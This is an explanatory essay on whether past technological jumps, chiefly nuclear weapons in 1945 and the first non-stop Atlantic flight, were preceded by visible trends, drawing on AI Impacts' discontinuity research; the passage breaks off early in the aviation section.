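# Were past technological jumps preceded by visible smooth trends?

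## What a technological jump is, and what would count as warning of one

A technological discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance that takes some measure of performance far beyond its earlier trend. Most progress is gradual. Ships get a little faster, bridges get a little longer, and extending the trend often gives a roughly correct forecast for the next few years. Occasionally, one advance brings as much progress as the earlier trend would have brought in a century or more. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, two airmen flew nonstop across the Atlantic at roughly four times the liners' record speed. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, released as much energy as thousands of times their own weight in TNT, while no earlier explosive had matched more than about twice its own weight.

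If a smooth trend pointed to a jump of this kind before it happened, a government or company that watched the right quantity could have prepared. But if such jumps come without a visible trend, a steady graph today is little evidence that no jump will come next year.

People who study the future of AI have explored this question most, and much of the evidence comes from the research project AI Impacts. It began by asking the public for examples, and *Discover* magazine reported that it would pay between $50 and $500 for a strong historical case of abrupt progress. The results went into *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo kept extending until 2020, when it covered 38 trends. They reasoned that a jump in AI would be more likely than gradual progress to surprise people and shift power suddenly. If a jump is likely,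 they argued, researchers should spend less effort working out when current trends reach human-level AI, and more on "how to prepare or be warned". Because the group deliberately looked for jumps, its sample gives at best a loose upper limit on how common they are.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The table shows each event with its headline metric, the quantity that jumped.

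| Event | Year | Headline metric |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure |
| *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | 1850s | Size of the largest ship |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second working Atlantic cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object |
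| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts (carries current without resistance) |

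### How to measure a jump in years

A technological jump is measured by how many years early the advance came. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure, which can be summarized in four steps.

1. Choose a metric and collect its record values over time.
2. Work out the past rate of progress, either linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year).
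3. Divide the new progress by that rate, to see how many years of ordinary progress it is worth.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the last record.

For a linear trend this gives

years early = (new record − last record) ÷ yearly gain − years elapsed

and for an exponential one

years early = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ yearly growth rate − years elapsed

where ln is the natural logarithm.

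Because of the subtraction, a metric that doesn't improve for a hundred years and then makes all the expected progress in an afternoon scores zero. The measure picks out advances that come earlier than expected, whether they felt sudden or gradual at the time.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Noisy or sparse series will produce surprising points by chance, so a researcher also looked at each jump and marked it as robust if they judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of a well-formed trend. The ten events in the table depend on this subjective judgement.

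Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the metric. For a cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, one could track the cotton it cleans per minute in ideal conditions, the cotton per worker per day, the cost, or even the number of injuries. A new machine might greatly improve one of these and barely change another. With enough ingenuity, anyone can construct a metric that jumps. The group gave the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street, which would have risen sharply when her household found a cheap shop. It tried to use only metrics that people care about. It also didn't score any point with fewer than two predecessors, since such a point has no trend to break. A related AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, sets aside cases in which a metric first rises from zero. The first aeroplane therefore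 doesn't count as a jump in the distance that aeroplanes fly. Aircraft could cause a jump only in a metric on which something else, in this case ships, had long held the record.

The George Washington Bridge shows how to measure a jump in years of earlier progress. The world's longest bridge span grew from 176 m in 1826 to 564 m in 1929, or about 3.77 m a year. The new bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 1,067 m, which added 503 m to the record. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 133.5 years, but it came after two. The bridge was therefore about 132 years early, which is the figure given in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020).

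That figure assumes a straight line, and the assumption can greatly change the size of the jump. In an invented series, the record stands at 100 units in 1900, 200 in 1950 and 800 in 1955. If the earlier trend was linear, progress had been running at 2 units a year, so the last 600 units represent 300 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that elapsed leaves a jump of 295 years, which is large. If the trend was exponential, the record had been doubling every 50 years, so going from 200 to 800 represents two doublings, or 100 years, and the jump is a moderate 95 years. A little more data would not settle which trend is right, because in 1925 the straight line passes through 150 and the exponential curve through 141, a gap that patchy historical records could easily hide.

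The bridge has the same weakness. Steady growth of about 1.1 per cent a year also takes 176 m to 564 m between 1826 and 1929, and against that curve the George Washington Bridge comes only about 54 years early. AI Impacts acknowledged that the history of bridge spans fits neither a straight line nor an exponential curve closely, and that the size of a jump depends on which period one extrapolates from. But when AI Impacts tried several straight lines, this bridge counted as a jump on every one, so it can be much clearer that a jump happened than how large it was. In ambiguous cases the group leaned towards exponential trends, which tends to make jumps look smaller.

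### Jumps, bends and thresholds

A jump is a change in a metric's level, while a change in growth rate is a lasting change in its pace of progress. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a metric has been gaining 2 units a year and begins to gain 20. Each year's gain then equals ten years of progress at the old rate, so it arrives nine years early, which is too little to count as even a moderate jump. After a decade, though, the metric is 90 years ahead of its old trend. The survey would record no jump, but a planner who relied on the old trend would be badly wrong. In practice, jumps and changes in growth rate often happen together, and Grace thought that in several cases the change in growth rate was the more basic event and the jump was the first part of it.

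According to a textbook on AI safety from CeSIA, a French research centre, even very fast progress is continuous if it follows a predictable pattern, and slow progress can still contain surprises. Whether extrapolation works therefore depends on how regular the trend is, not how fast it is.

Smooth progress can produce a jump when a method has to cross a threshold, which is a value of some quantity below which the method gives nothing useful on the headline metric and above which it works. For Atlantic flight, the quantity was range. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic crossing record until they could fly all the way across. Once they could, as Grace explained, years of gradual gains in speed could enter the record on a single day. An enabling trend is a steady improvement, like the increase in range, that determines when a new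 method can start to count on the headline metric.

Crossing a threshold does not guarantee a jump. If aeroplanes had been able to cross the ocean when they were only about as fast as liners, they would have barely changed the speed record at first and then pulled ahead gradually. For a jump, the new method has to improve faster than the old one and stay below the threshold long enough to build up a lead. Grace left open how common this pattern is.

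### Describing the past and simulating a forecast

All of these measurements describe what happened, but they do not directly show what anybody could have expected. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020), written after some disagreement within AI Impacts about the project's purpose, distinguishes how progress went in the past from how well a forecaster would have done at the time. The second question includes how often the forecaster would have seen hints that a jump was coming. For many trends the same calculation answers both questions, since a naive forecaster would have extended any clear line leading up to the jump. Korzekwa gave three situations in which the answers differ.

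Later data can clear up a trend that was ambiguous at the time. By the first Atlantic flight in 1919, progress in steamship crossings fit either a linear or an exponential trend, and only later crossings showed that it was linear. Measured against that linear trend, the flight came centuries early, but a forecaster in 1919 who assumed an exponential trend would have been wrong by much less.

A historian today may also have information that no single person had at the time. Records for bridges, buildings and altitude came from different parts of the world, and Korzekwa doubted that anyone had them all in one place.

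Finally, specific knowledge of a project can make the trend line irrelevant. The second Atlantic telegraph cable was nearly as big an advance on the first as the first had been on sending letters by ship. But the first cable had worked very badly, and the second performed about as well as other good cables of its day. A sensible forecaster in the early 1860s would have asked how soon someone would pay for another attempt and get an ordinary cable to work, and the trend line would have helped little with either question.

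The George Washington Bridge illustrates this better than any of Korzekwa's own cases. Someone who had only the span record in 1929 would have predicted about 572 m for 1931, but someone who read a New York newspaper would have known that construction of a span nearly twice the record length had begun in September 1927. The figure of 132 years is a fair description of the jump but useless as a measure of how surprising it was.

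AI Impacts mostly stuck to description, and Korzekwa explained why. Descriptions are easier to reuse and to compare across technologies, and researchers don't have to guess what a hypothetical forecaster would have thought about weapons in, say, 1944. It is also easier to start with a description and build towards a test of forecasts than to do the reverse. These are good reasons for a survey, but judging whether there was warning of a jump requires simulating a forecast, case by case, from what people knew at the time. Where the data allow, one can run a hindcast, which gives a forecasting method only the data from before some past date and compares its forecast with what followed.

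### What would count as warning

The useful measure of warning is lead time, the time between the first sign from which an informed observer could have expected the jump and the jump itself. "Could have expected" is a demanding standard, because almost any invention has precursors that look significant in hindsight, and a sign that would have led to as many false alarms as correct predictions gives little warning.

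The simplest warning would be an upward bend in the headline metric itself before the jump. If the metric had been growing linearly, its yearly gain would start to rise; if it had been growing exponentially, its percentage growth rate would have to rise, which is a stricter test than rapid growth alone. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) illustrates the difference with t·e^(kt), where t is time and k a constant. This quantity outgrows an ordinary exponential, but its growth rate, k + 1/t, falls over time. Anyone who already follows the metric can see a bend, but it may come too late. AI Impacts treated one surprising point as a possible fluke and recognised a faster trend only after two in a row. An observer who followed that rule would get no warning of a jump that arrived in a single step.

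An enabling trend that nears a threshold can give much longer notice, and sometimes a date. Suppose aircraft range is 400 miles and doubles every three years, and the ocean crossing needs 1,600. Range will reach the threshold after two doublings, in six years. If the doubling time might be anywhere from two to five years, the threshold is four to ten years off, which is still a usable forecast. To make it, an observer must know which quantity matters and roughly where the threshold lies, and must notice that the new method would already beat the old one on the headline metric if it could be used. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), by a committee of the US National Research Council, gives a civilian example. Someone who knew the petrol price at which drivers would switch, and the price and performance that batteries would need to reach, could track the approach of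 a sudden shift in how cars are powered.

The same committee warned that forecasters who rely only on historical data come to expect gradual change and leave themselves open to surprise. This is a reason to look beyond trends, to theory or a crude demonstration that something far better is possible. A calculation may show that a source holds vastly more energy than any fuel in use, or a laboratory device may work badly for a few seconds. A funded engineering design, like that of the George Washington Bridge, is especially strong evidence of this kind. But proof that something is possible often doesn't show when it will happen, and sometimes doesn't show who will want it. According to a later report from the National Academies, the Council's parent body, the disruptive potential of a technology often becomes evident only in hindsight.

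An observer also cannot count on the same indicator to work twice. In *Indicators of discontinuous technological change*, Ehrnberg and Jacobsson (1997) tested several possible warning signals against two major changes in the machine-tool industry. When computer-controlled tools replaced conventional ones, relative prices and the entry of new firms changed first, while patents and publications increased only when the new tools were already spreading widely. In the later move to flexible manufacturing systems, which link such tools together, the entry of new firms and publications increased some years before wide adoption. Someone who had learned from the first case to ignore publications would have missed an early signal in the second. Two cases from one industry cannot establish a rule, and Ehrnberg and Jacobsson concluded that researchers did not yet understand when each indicator works.

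Even a clear sign warns only the people who can see and understand it. Prices and physics papers are both public, but few people can read a physics paper well enough to act on it, and a test result inside a company or an army may reach only a few dozen people. The National Research Council committee held that no single group could capture every signal. It wanted forecasting systems open to as many contributors as possible, partly because a weak signal becomes stronger when combined with others. Secrecy makes this harder. Korzekwa thought it plausible that when the first atomic bomb went off in 1945, nobody knew the state of both the American and the German projects.

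## Nuclear weapons, 1945

Engineers compare explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder, the oldest known explosive, has a factor of about 0.5, and over the next thousand years or so chemists raised the record only to about 2. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. This figure slightly understates the advance because it counts the weight of the whole bomb, while the figures for chemical explosives leave out the casing.

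In round numbers, the record doubled twice in rising from 0.5 to 2, or about once every 500 years. The jump from 2 to 4,500 is a little over 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 5,500 years at the old rate. With more exact figures, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. An exponential trend that leaves out gunpowder gives over 3,000 years, while a straight line through the round numbers gives about three million. The size of the jump is therefore very uncertain, but all of these estimates are far above the 100 years that make a discontinuity large.

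The earlier record showed no sign of the coming jump. After the jump, the growth rate changed as well as the level. By 1960, the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT for their weight (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*), so the record had doubled about ten times in the fifteen years after Fat Man.

The cost of explosive energy shows no comparable jump. AI Impacts collected these estimates, in 2014 dollars:

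| Explosive | Year | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT | 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of building one more | 1946 | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average including development | 1946 | $111,000 |

The evidence behind the table is thin. The TNT price comes from a US congressional hearing a quarter-century before Fat Man, and it covers only the explosive, not the rest of a bomb. The cost of one more atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot answered "about $25 million". That is some $335 million in 2014 money, which AI Impacts divided by the bomb's explosive power of 20,000 tons. The average spreads the cost of the whole wartime project over the nine bombs the United States had built by 1946. Without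 a longer series of earlier prices, there is no trend against which to measure a jump.

Still, on these figures, explosive energy per dollar did not change remarkably in 1945. But one aircraft could now deliver as much explosive energy to a target as thousands could before.

### What physicists knew before fission

The power of earlier explosives did not foreshadow the atomic bomb, but physicists had known for decades that atoms held far more energy than chemical explosives. In 1903 Rutherford and Soddy, at McGill University, estimated that a gram of radium would give off at least 100 million calories as it decayed. They multiplied the energy of one ejected particle by the probable number of atoms in a gram and allowed for the five stages of decay they knew of. The most energetic chemical reaction they knew for its weight, between hydrogen and oxygen, releases about 4,000 calories per gram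 of water formed. They concluded that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. They thought ordinary atoms probably held similar stores of energy, which stay hidden because those atoms do not decay.

So the rough scale of a possible jump was visible 42 years ahead. But the same paper also showed why nobody could use the energy. Uranium decays so slowly that, by the paper's estimate, less than a milligram in every gram would change in a million years, and no one knew how to speed up the decay.

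A second line of evidence appeared around 1920. Francis Aston, a Cambridge physicist who weighed atoms very precisely, found that a helium atom is slightly lighter than the four hydrogen atoms that could form it. Einstein's equation E = mc² implies that the missing mass corresponds to an enormous amount of energy. Aston thought that whoever learned to release it would command powers beyond science fiction, but he saw a remote possibility that the reaction would spread to all the hydrogen on Earth and turn the planet into "a new star". *Would Blow the Earth and All to Pieces*, an Associated Press newspaper story, reported one of Aston's lectures, including the reassurance that the chance of this was practically negligible.

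People disagreed widely about when, or whether, anyone would tap this energy. In the chapter *The New Source of Energy* of H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist solves the problem in 1933 and practical use follows about twenty years later. *The Power of the Atom* reported in 1923 that Rutherford was doubtful. In 1924 the physicist Oliver Lodge thought it would probably happen within fifty years, according to the newspaper report *Mighty Atom*.

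Rutherford was blunter ten years later. On 11 September 1933, by then the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, he opened a discussion at the annual meeting of the British Association, a society that promotes science. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that he thought experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be "moonshine". *Nature*'s report of the discussion, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), remarked that physics had changed almost completely since the Association last met in the same city, 26 years before.

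Rutherford had helped to measure the energy in atoms, but he doubted the means of releasing it. He was right about the methods of the time. Physicists split atoms by firing charged particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and wanted to prove Rutherford wrong. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge and so enters atomic nuclei easily. While crossing a street, Szilard realised that he would not need a beam of particles if he could find an element whose atoms each gave off two neutrons when one neutron split them. Each split atom could then split two more, and the number would double at every step. About 81 doublings would be enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Herbert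 Anderson, a physicist who later helped build the first reactor, told this story in his 1974 memoir *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* and thought that Wells's novel had prepared Szilard for the idea.

In spring 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, which he assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not yet have a material that would sustain the reaction. His candidate, beryllium, turned out to be unsuitable, and he had to wait almost five years for a better one.

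The wait could have been much shorter. In 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and found products that he could not identify. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), he had split the uranium atom, but neither he nor anyone else realised it until early 1939.

### From fission to a bomb on paper

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom is only a little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch concluded that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process now called fission. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electron volts, whereas burning a fuel releases only a few electron volts per atom.

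By Anderson's account, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought news of the discovery to New York on 16 January 1939, and Anderson and his colleagues at Columbia University detected the energy of fission on 25 January. The next day, at a conference in Washington, Fermi suggested that a splitting uranium atom might also emit neutrons, and physicists rushed to call their laboratories. On 30 January, less than six weeks after the discovery, an American news agency, Science Service, described a world on the brink of atomic power.

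By April, teams in Paris and New York had published evidence that uranium gives off fast neutrons when it splits. Anyone who read the physics journals could see that uranium was now a plausible material for Szilard's chain reaction. It was much less clear whether the reaction could make a bomb that an aircraft could carry. Bohr had suggested that almost all the fission came from uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and nobody had separated more than tiny amounts of it.

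In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist in Britain, considered what would happen if someone did separate it. In a memorandum for the British government, Frisch and Peierls, in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, described a "super-bomb" as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. The technical part, Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, took the critical radius to be 2.1 centimetres. A smaller sphere of uranium-235 would lose too many neutrons through its surface to keep a chain reaction going. A larger one would explode, with an energy of

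E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²) (√(r/r₀) − 1)

where M is the mass of uranium, r the radius of the sphere, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 2.7. For a sphere of about 5 kilograms, twice the critical radius, they took τ to be four billionths of a second. The formula then gives an energy equal to several thousand tons of dynamite, about a tenth of all the fission energy in the uranium.

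Frisch and Peierls got some of their numbers badly wrong. They estimated a critical mass of about 600 grams of uranium, a sphere with a radius of 2.1 centimetres, but the real figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, a 2024 reanalysis, judges their estimate far too low but their reasoning fundamentally sound. Their forecast of the bomb's power was also about twenty times too small. They were right that a large industrial effort could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb, and that the bomb would be far stronger than any chemical one. A British committee adopted the idea, and its final report in the summer of 1941 had a significant influence on the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

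### The Chicago reactor as a forecast

Plutonium offered a second route to a bomb. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which can absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium, and physicists expected plutonium to split as readily as uranium-235. To make it in quantity, they needed a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium. Fermi's group built the first reactor for this, which they called a pile, from graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago in November 1942. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235.

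Whether a pile works depends on its multiplication factor, k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Below k = 1 every chain dies out, and above it the chains grow. Uranium always gives off a few neutrons of its own accord, so the pile contains a natural source. If the source supplies S neutrons, the next generation has kS, the one after that k²S, and so on. For k below 1, the total is

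S × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S ÷ (1 − k)

so the pile amplifies its source by 1/(1 − k).

| k | Amplification, 1/(1 − k) | Reciprocal, 1 − k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The neutron count rises tenfold as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99, and tenfold again from 0.99 to 0.999. Its reciprocal falls linearly as k rises and reaches zero exactly at the threshold. Both contain the same information, but only the reciprocal can be extended to the threshold in a straight line.

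The enabling trend was the improvement in k, because physicists first had to find out whether a pile of any size could sustain a chain reaction. In September 1941 Fermi's group tested a column of graphite and uranium oxide 11 feet high and got a k of 0.87 for an infinitely large pile of the same materials. Because this was below 1, even an infinite pile would not have sustained a reaction, and it would have amplified its neutron source less than eightfold. Anderson recalled that the group was still fairly hopeful, because they could think of enough improvements in purity, density and layout. They went on to test better materials in about thirty small piles. By the time they built the full pile, the best arrangement had reached 1.07 and the others 1.03 to 1.04, according to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official 1945 account.

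From then on, the question was how large the pile had to be. Neutrons escape through a pile's surface, and a larger pile loses a smaller share of them, so each new layer raised the k of the actual structure. UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* reports that Fermi had begun weekly lectures in September on the measurements that would show when the pile would go critical (when k would reach 1).

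Every night the crew left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The simple reciprocal of this count, A, needed a correction. Even if the materials had a k of exactly 1, so that no finite pile could ever go critical, the count at the centre would still grow with the square of the pile's radius, R. Fermi therefore plotted R²/A. If that stayed constant, the pile was going nowhere, and if it fell, it would reach zero at the critical layer. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a report that the government declassified only in 1951, gave the readings, among them these:

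| Layers built | Count per minute, A | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

From layer 15 to layer 45, the count grew by about 12 per cent a layer, which looked like an ordinary exponential trend. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a count of about 3,900 at layer 54, less than a third of the actual count, and would have had no reason to expect anything special two layers later.

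R²/A pointed to a threshold from the start, although the first forecasts were too early. A straight line through the values for layers 15 and 25 reaches zero between layers 47 and 48. The same method gives layer 49 or 50 from layers 25 and 36, layer 53 from layers 36 and 45, and layer 56 from layers 51 and 54. The forecasts moved later because the curve flattened as it fell, and forecasting the threshold too early was safer for the crew than forecasting it too late.

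The same thing seems to have happened in November 1943, when another team loaded the next reactor, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In a recollection from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the people there said that after each batch of uranium, the team extrapolated that two more would be enough, until a new data point suddenly showed that the next batch would be too much.

First-hand accounts agree that Fermi predicted the critical layer, but they differ in detail. The U.S. Department of Energy pamphlet, which draws on interviews from 1946, says he predicted it "almost to the exact brick" days in advance. Fermi wrote in his report only that the values converged to zero at about the 56th layer and that the crew stopped at the 57th. Anderson, who led the night shift, wrote in 1974 that Fermi refined his estimate after every shift and that they could tell in advance that the 57th layer, due on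 the night of 1 December, would be enough. In a 1965 interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Anderson put the critical layer at the 51st or 53rd, but said repeatedly that he did not remember exactly. Fermi's report is better evidence for the layer's number than Anderson's recollections.

The claim that Fermi could predict the exact brick at which the pile would go critical is probably a little exaggerated. At layer 45, the crews had roughly three days of work left at about four layers a day, and a straight-line extrapolation would have been off by about three layers. Fermi drew a curve and knew which materials would go into the remaining layers, so he may have done better. Estimates from before construction were certainly worse. The pile went critical at only three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimate.

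On 2 December the crew pulled out the last neutron-absorbing control rod in stages. At each stage Fermi marked where the recording pen would level off, and the pen levelled off there, until the last stage, when it kept climbing. With all the rods out, k was about 1.0006. The reaction doubled only about once a minute because a small share of fission neutrons emerge late. Fermi's group let it reach about half a watt. Anderson remembered the day as largely a show, with "really no surprises at all".

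Fermi could forecast the threshold because theory placed it at k = 1 and because the pile gave a measurable signal long before it got there. That signal had no practical use. In a debate about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that there had been an almost critical pile an hour earlier, but such systems gave little net power (Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021)). An outsider waiting for useful output would have seen nothing until after the pile passed the threshold.

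### Why the jump was so large

Grace argued that critical mass, the obvious explanation for the jump in the explosives record, explains very little. There is no explosion below critical mass and an enormous one above it, which seems to explain why nuclear weapons did not overtake TNT gradually. But critical mass makes an individual pile change suddenly, while the record compares different weapons over the years, and chemical explosives depend on chain reactions too. Grace was answering people who compare a future self-improving AI to a pile that goes critical.

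Her main argument is that critical mass could explain why the progress came in one step instead of several, but not why there was so much of it. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if critical mass had played no part and weapons had grown steadily stronger over those seven years, explosives would still have made about 7,000 years of progress in seven.

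She traced most of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A second essay, *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), lists the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules and compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in the list, holds 142. The list has nothing between that and the poorest nuclear source, the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which gives about 580,000. The fission of uranium gives about 80 million. Fat Man released only about one four-thousandth of the energy that its total weight in uranium could yield, but it was still thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

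But a better source of energy does not guarantee a jump. As Grace noted, jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, yet the first jet cars to take the speed record were only slightly faster than their rivals. The first nuclear weapons could likewise have used their energy so inefficiently that they barely beat TNT. Grace thought critical mass prevented this. A nuclear weapon has to contain enough material to keep the reaction going, so feeble ones were, in her words, "basically out".

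A commenter on her essay disagreed. A bomb made with low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted, yielding less than a thousand tons of TNT, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons. Another reader replied that the record measures power for a given weight. By that measure, even the Davy Crockett was far more powerful than TNT, since its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms.

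According to the formula in the 1940 memorandum, a bomb of exactly the critical radius releases no energy, so in principle a nuclear bomb can be arbitrarily weak. But the energy rises very steeply above that radius. Frisch and Peierls expected a 1-kilogram bomb to be about 500 times weaker than a 5-kilogram one, but still equal to roughly ten tons of dynamite, or some ten thousand times its own weight. To make a nuclear weapon no more powerful than its weight in TNT, a designer would have had to stop just above the critical mass, using nearly all the uranium that a much stronger bomb needed. Extra weight could not have closed the gap either, since a device with Fat Man's power would have had to weigh about 20,000 tons to do no better than TNT. Critical mass therefore helps to explain why nobody built a feeble bomb first, while the difference in energy per kilogram between nuclear and chemical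 explosives explains the size of the jump.

Wartime spending mainly affected when the bomb was built. The United States spent about $2 billion in the dollars of the time, roughly one per cent of its 1943 economic output, and Grace understood that about half of this went on enriching uranium by several methods in parallel. A poorer or more patient country would have built a similar bomb later. Grace suggested two ways the physics might have encouraged the spending. If no cheap, weak version exists, a government has to buy the expensive one or nothing. And if the bomb was a bargain, a country at war would keep spending more to get it sooner until it was no longer a bargain, which might be why the first bombs cost about as much as TNT for the same energy. She called these guesses speculative, and the cost data are too weak to test them.

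Grace argued that if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons each year, they would still at some point have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones. The late discovery of fission compressed development into seven years, which by chance included the largest war in history. If Fermi had understood his results in 1934, the bomb might have come earlier, but it would have broken the record by about the same factor.

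The figure of 7,000 years also depends heavily on how slowly chemical explosives had been improving. If their power had been doubling every two years, as the number of transistors on a computer chip did for decades, the same leap from 2 to 4,500 would have equaled about 22 years of progress, a moderate discontinuity.

### Who had warning, and how secrecy cut it short

The first nuclear explosion was the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. How much warning there was depends on who was looking and how strong a sign they needed.

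| Observer | Sign | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists | Estimate of the energy in atoms, 1903 | 42 years |
| Szilard | Idea of a chain reaction, autumn 1933 | Almost 12 years |
| Physicists | News of fission, January 1939 | 6½ years |
| The public | First press reports, January 1939 | 6½ years |
| US government | Fermi's visit to the Navy, March 1939 | 6 years 4 months |
| British government | Frisch–Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | 5 years 4 months |

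The signs from 1903 and 1933 were too weak to act on because they came without a usable material or a date. For physicists, the most defensible estimate of the warning they had is about six and a half years, because fission was a specific, repeatable result that pointed directly to a chain reaction. Even then, they disagreed about what to expect. Anderson recalled Szilard joking that to Fermi, being conservative meant playing down the chance that the chain reaction would work, while to Szilard it meant assuming that it would and taking precautions.

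The American government had almost as much notice as the physicists but was slow to act on it. Fermi's visit to the Navy led to nothing, probably because he and a colleague had made the case so cautiously. In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter, written by Szilard and signed by Einstein, that described a chain reaction as almost certain and a bomb as less certain. At the meeting that followed, an Army officer argued that wars are won by morale, not weapons, but then agreed to provide $6,000 for graphite. Most members of the government's Uranium Committee doubted that atomic power would come in time to affect the war. The all-out effort began only on 6 December 1941, three years and seven months before the first bomb test.

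The public's lead time is the most misleading figure in the table, because public news of uranium research stopped. Fermi recalled in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1* that in 1939 he, Szilard, Anderson and another physicist, Walter Zinn, privately agreed to delay publication for fear of helping the Nazis. Szilard failed to persuade the French team to do the same. Szilard then chose Anderson's doctoral thesis, on how uranium absorbs neutrons, as the first paper to withhold as an example to others. After that, the editors of the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, could ask other authors to hold back their work on uranium. The government later made secrecy compulsory.

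This hid the measurements that a forecaster needed. An outsider who had read every paper up to early 1940 knew that a chain reaction might be possible, but not that k had reached 0.87 in September 1941 and passed 1 the following year, or that a reactor was running by the end of 1942. From the public evidence, a bomb might have been three years away or thirty. Inside the project, Fermi could predict which layer would make the pile go critical.

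The secrecy also kept people very close to the work uninformed. Fermi's wife, Laura, later wrote in an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency that a "lid of secrecy" had cut her off from all news of what he was doing. The rubber company Goodyear made a huge square balloon to enclose the Chicago pile without learning its purpose. A careful reader of the *Physical Review* might have noticed that papers on uranium had become scarce and guessed that someone was taking the bomb seriously, but would not have known how far the work had progressed.

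## Powered flight and the first non-stop Atlantic crossing, 1903 to 1919

Aviators' progress toward crossing the Atlantic was public, unlike that of Fermi's group, which measured its approach to a threshold in secret. Newspapers printed each new distance record, and anyone could compare it with the width of the ocean. The first non-stop crossing, in June 1919, is therefore a good test of whether an outsider could have seen a jump coming.

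The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in December 1903, does not count as a jump in AI Impacts' sense because it beat no record held by an older kind of machine, but it surprised far more people.

### What was improving before 1903

In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides, the longest about 250 metres, and published tables of the lift that curved wings produce. Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers in Dayton, Ohio, used those tables to help design their early gliders. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. The glider they designed from the results flew in 1902 much as they had predicted, with a best glide of about 190 metres.

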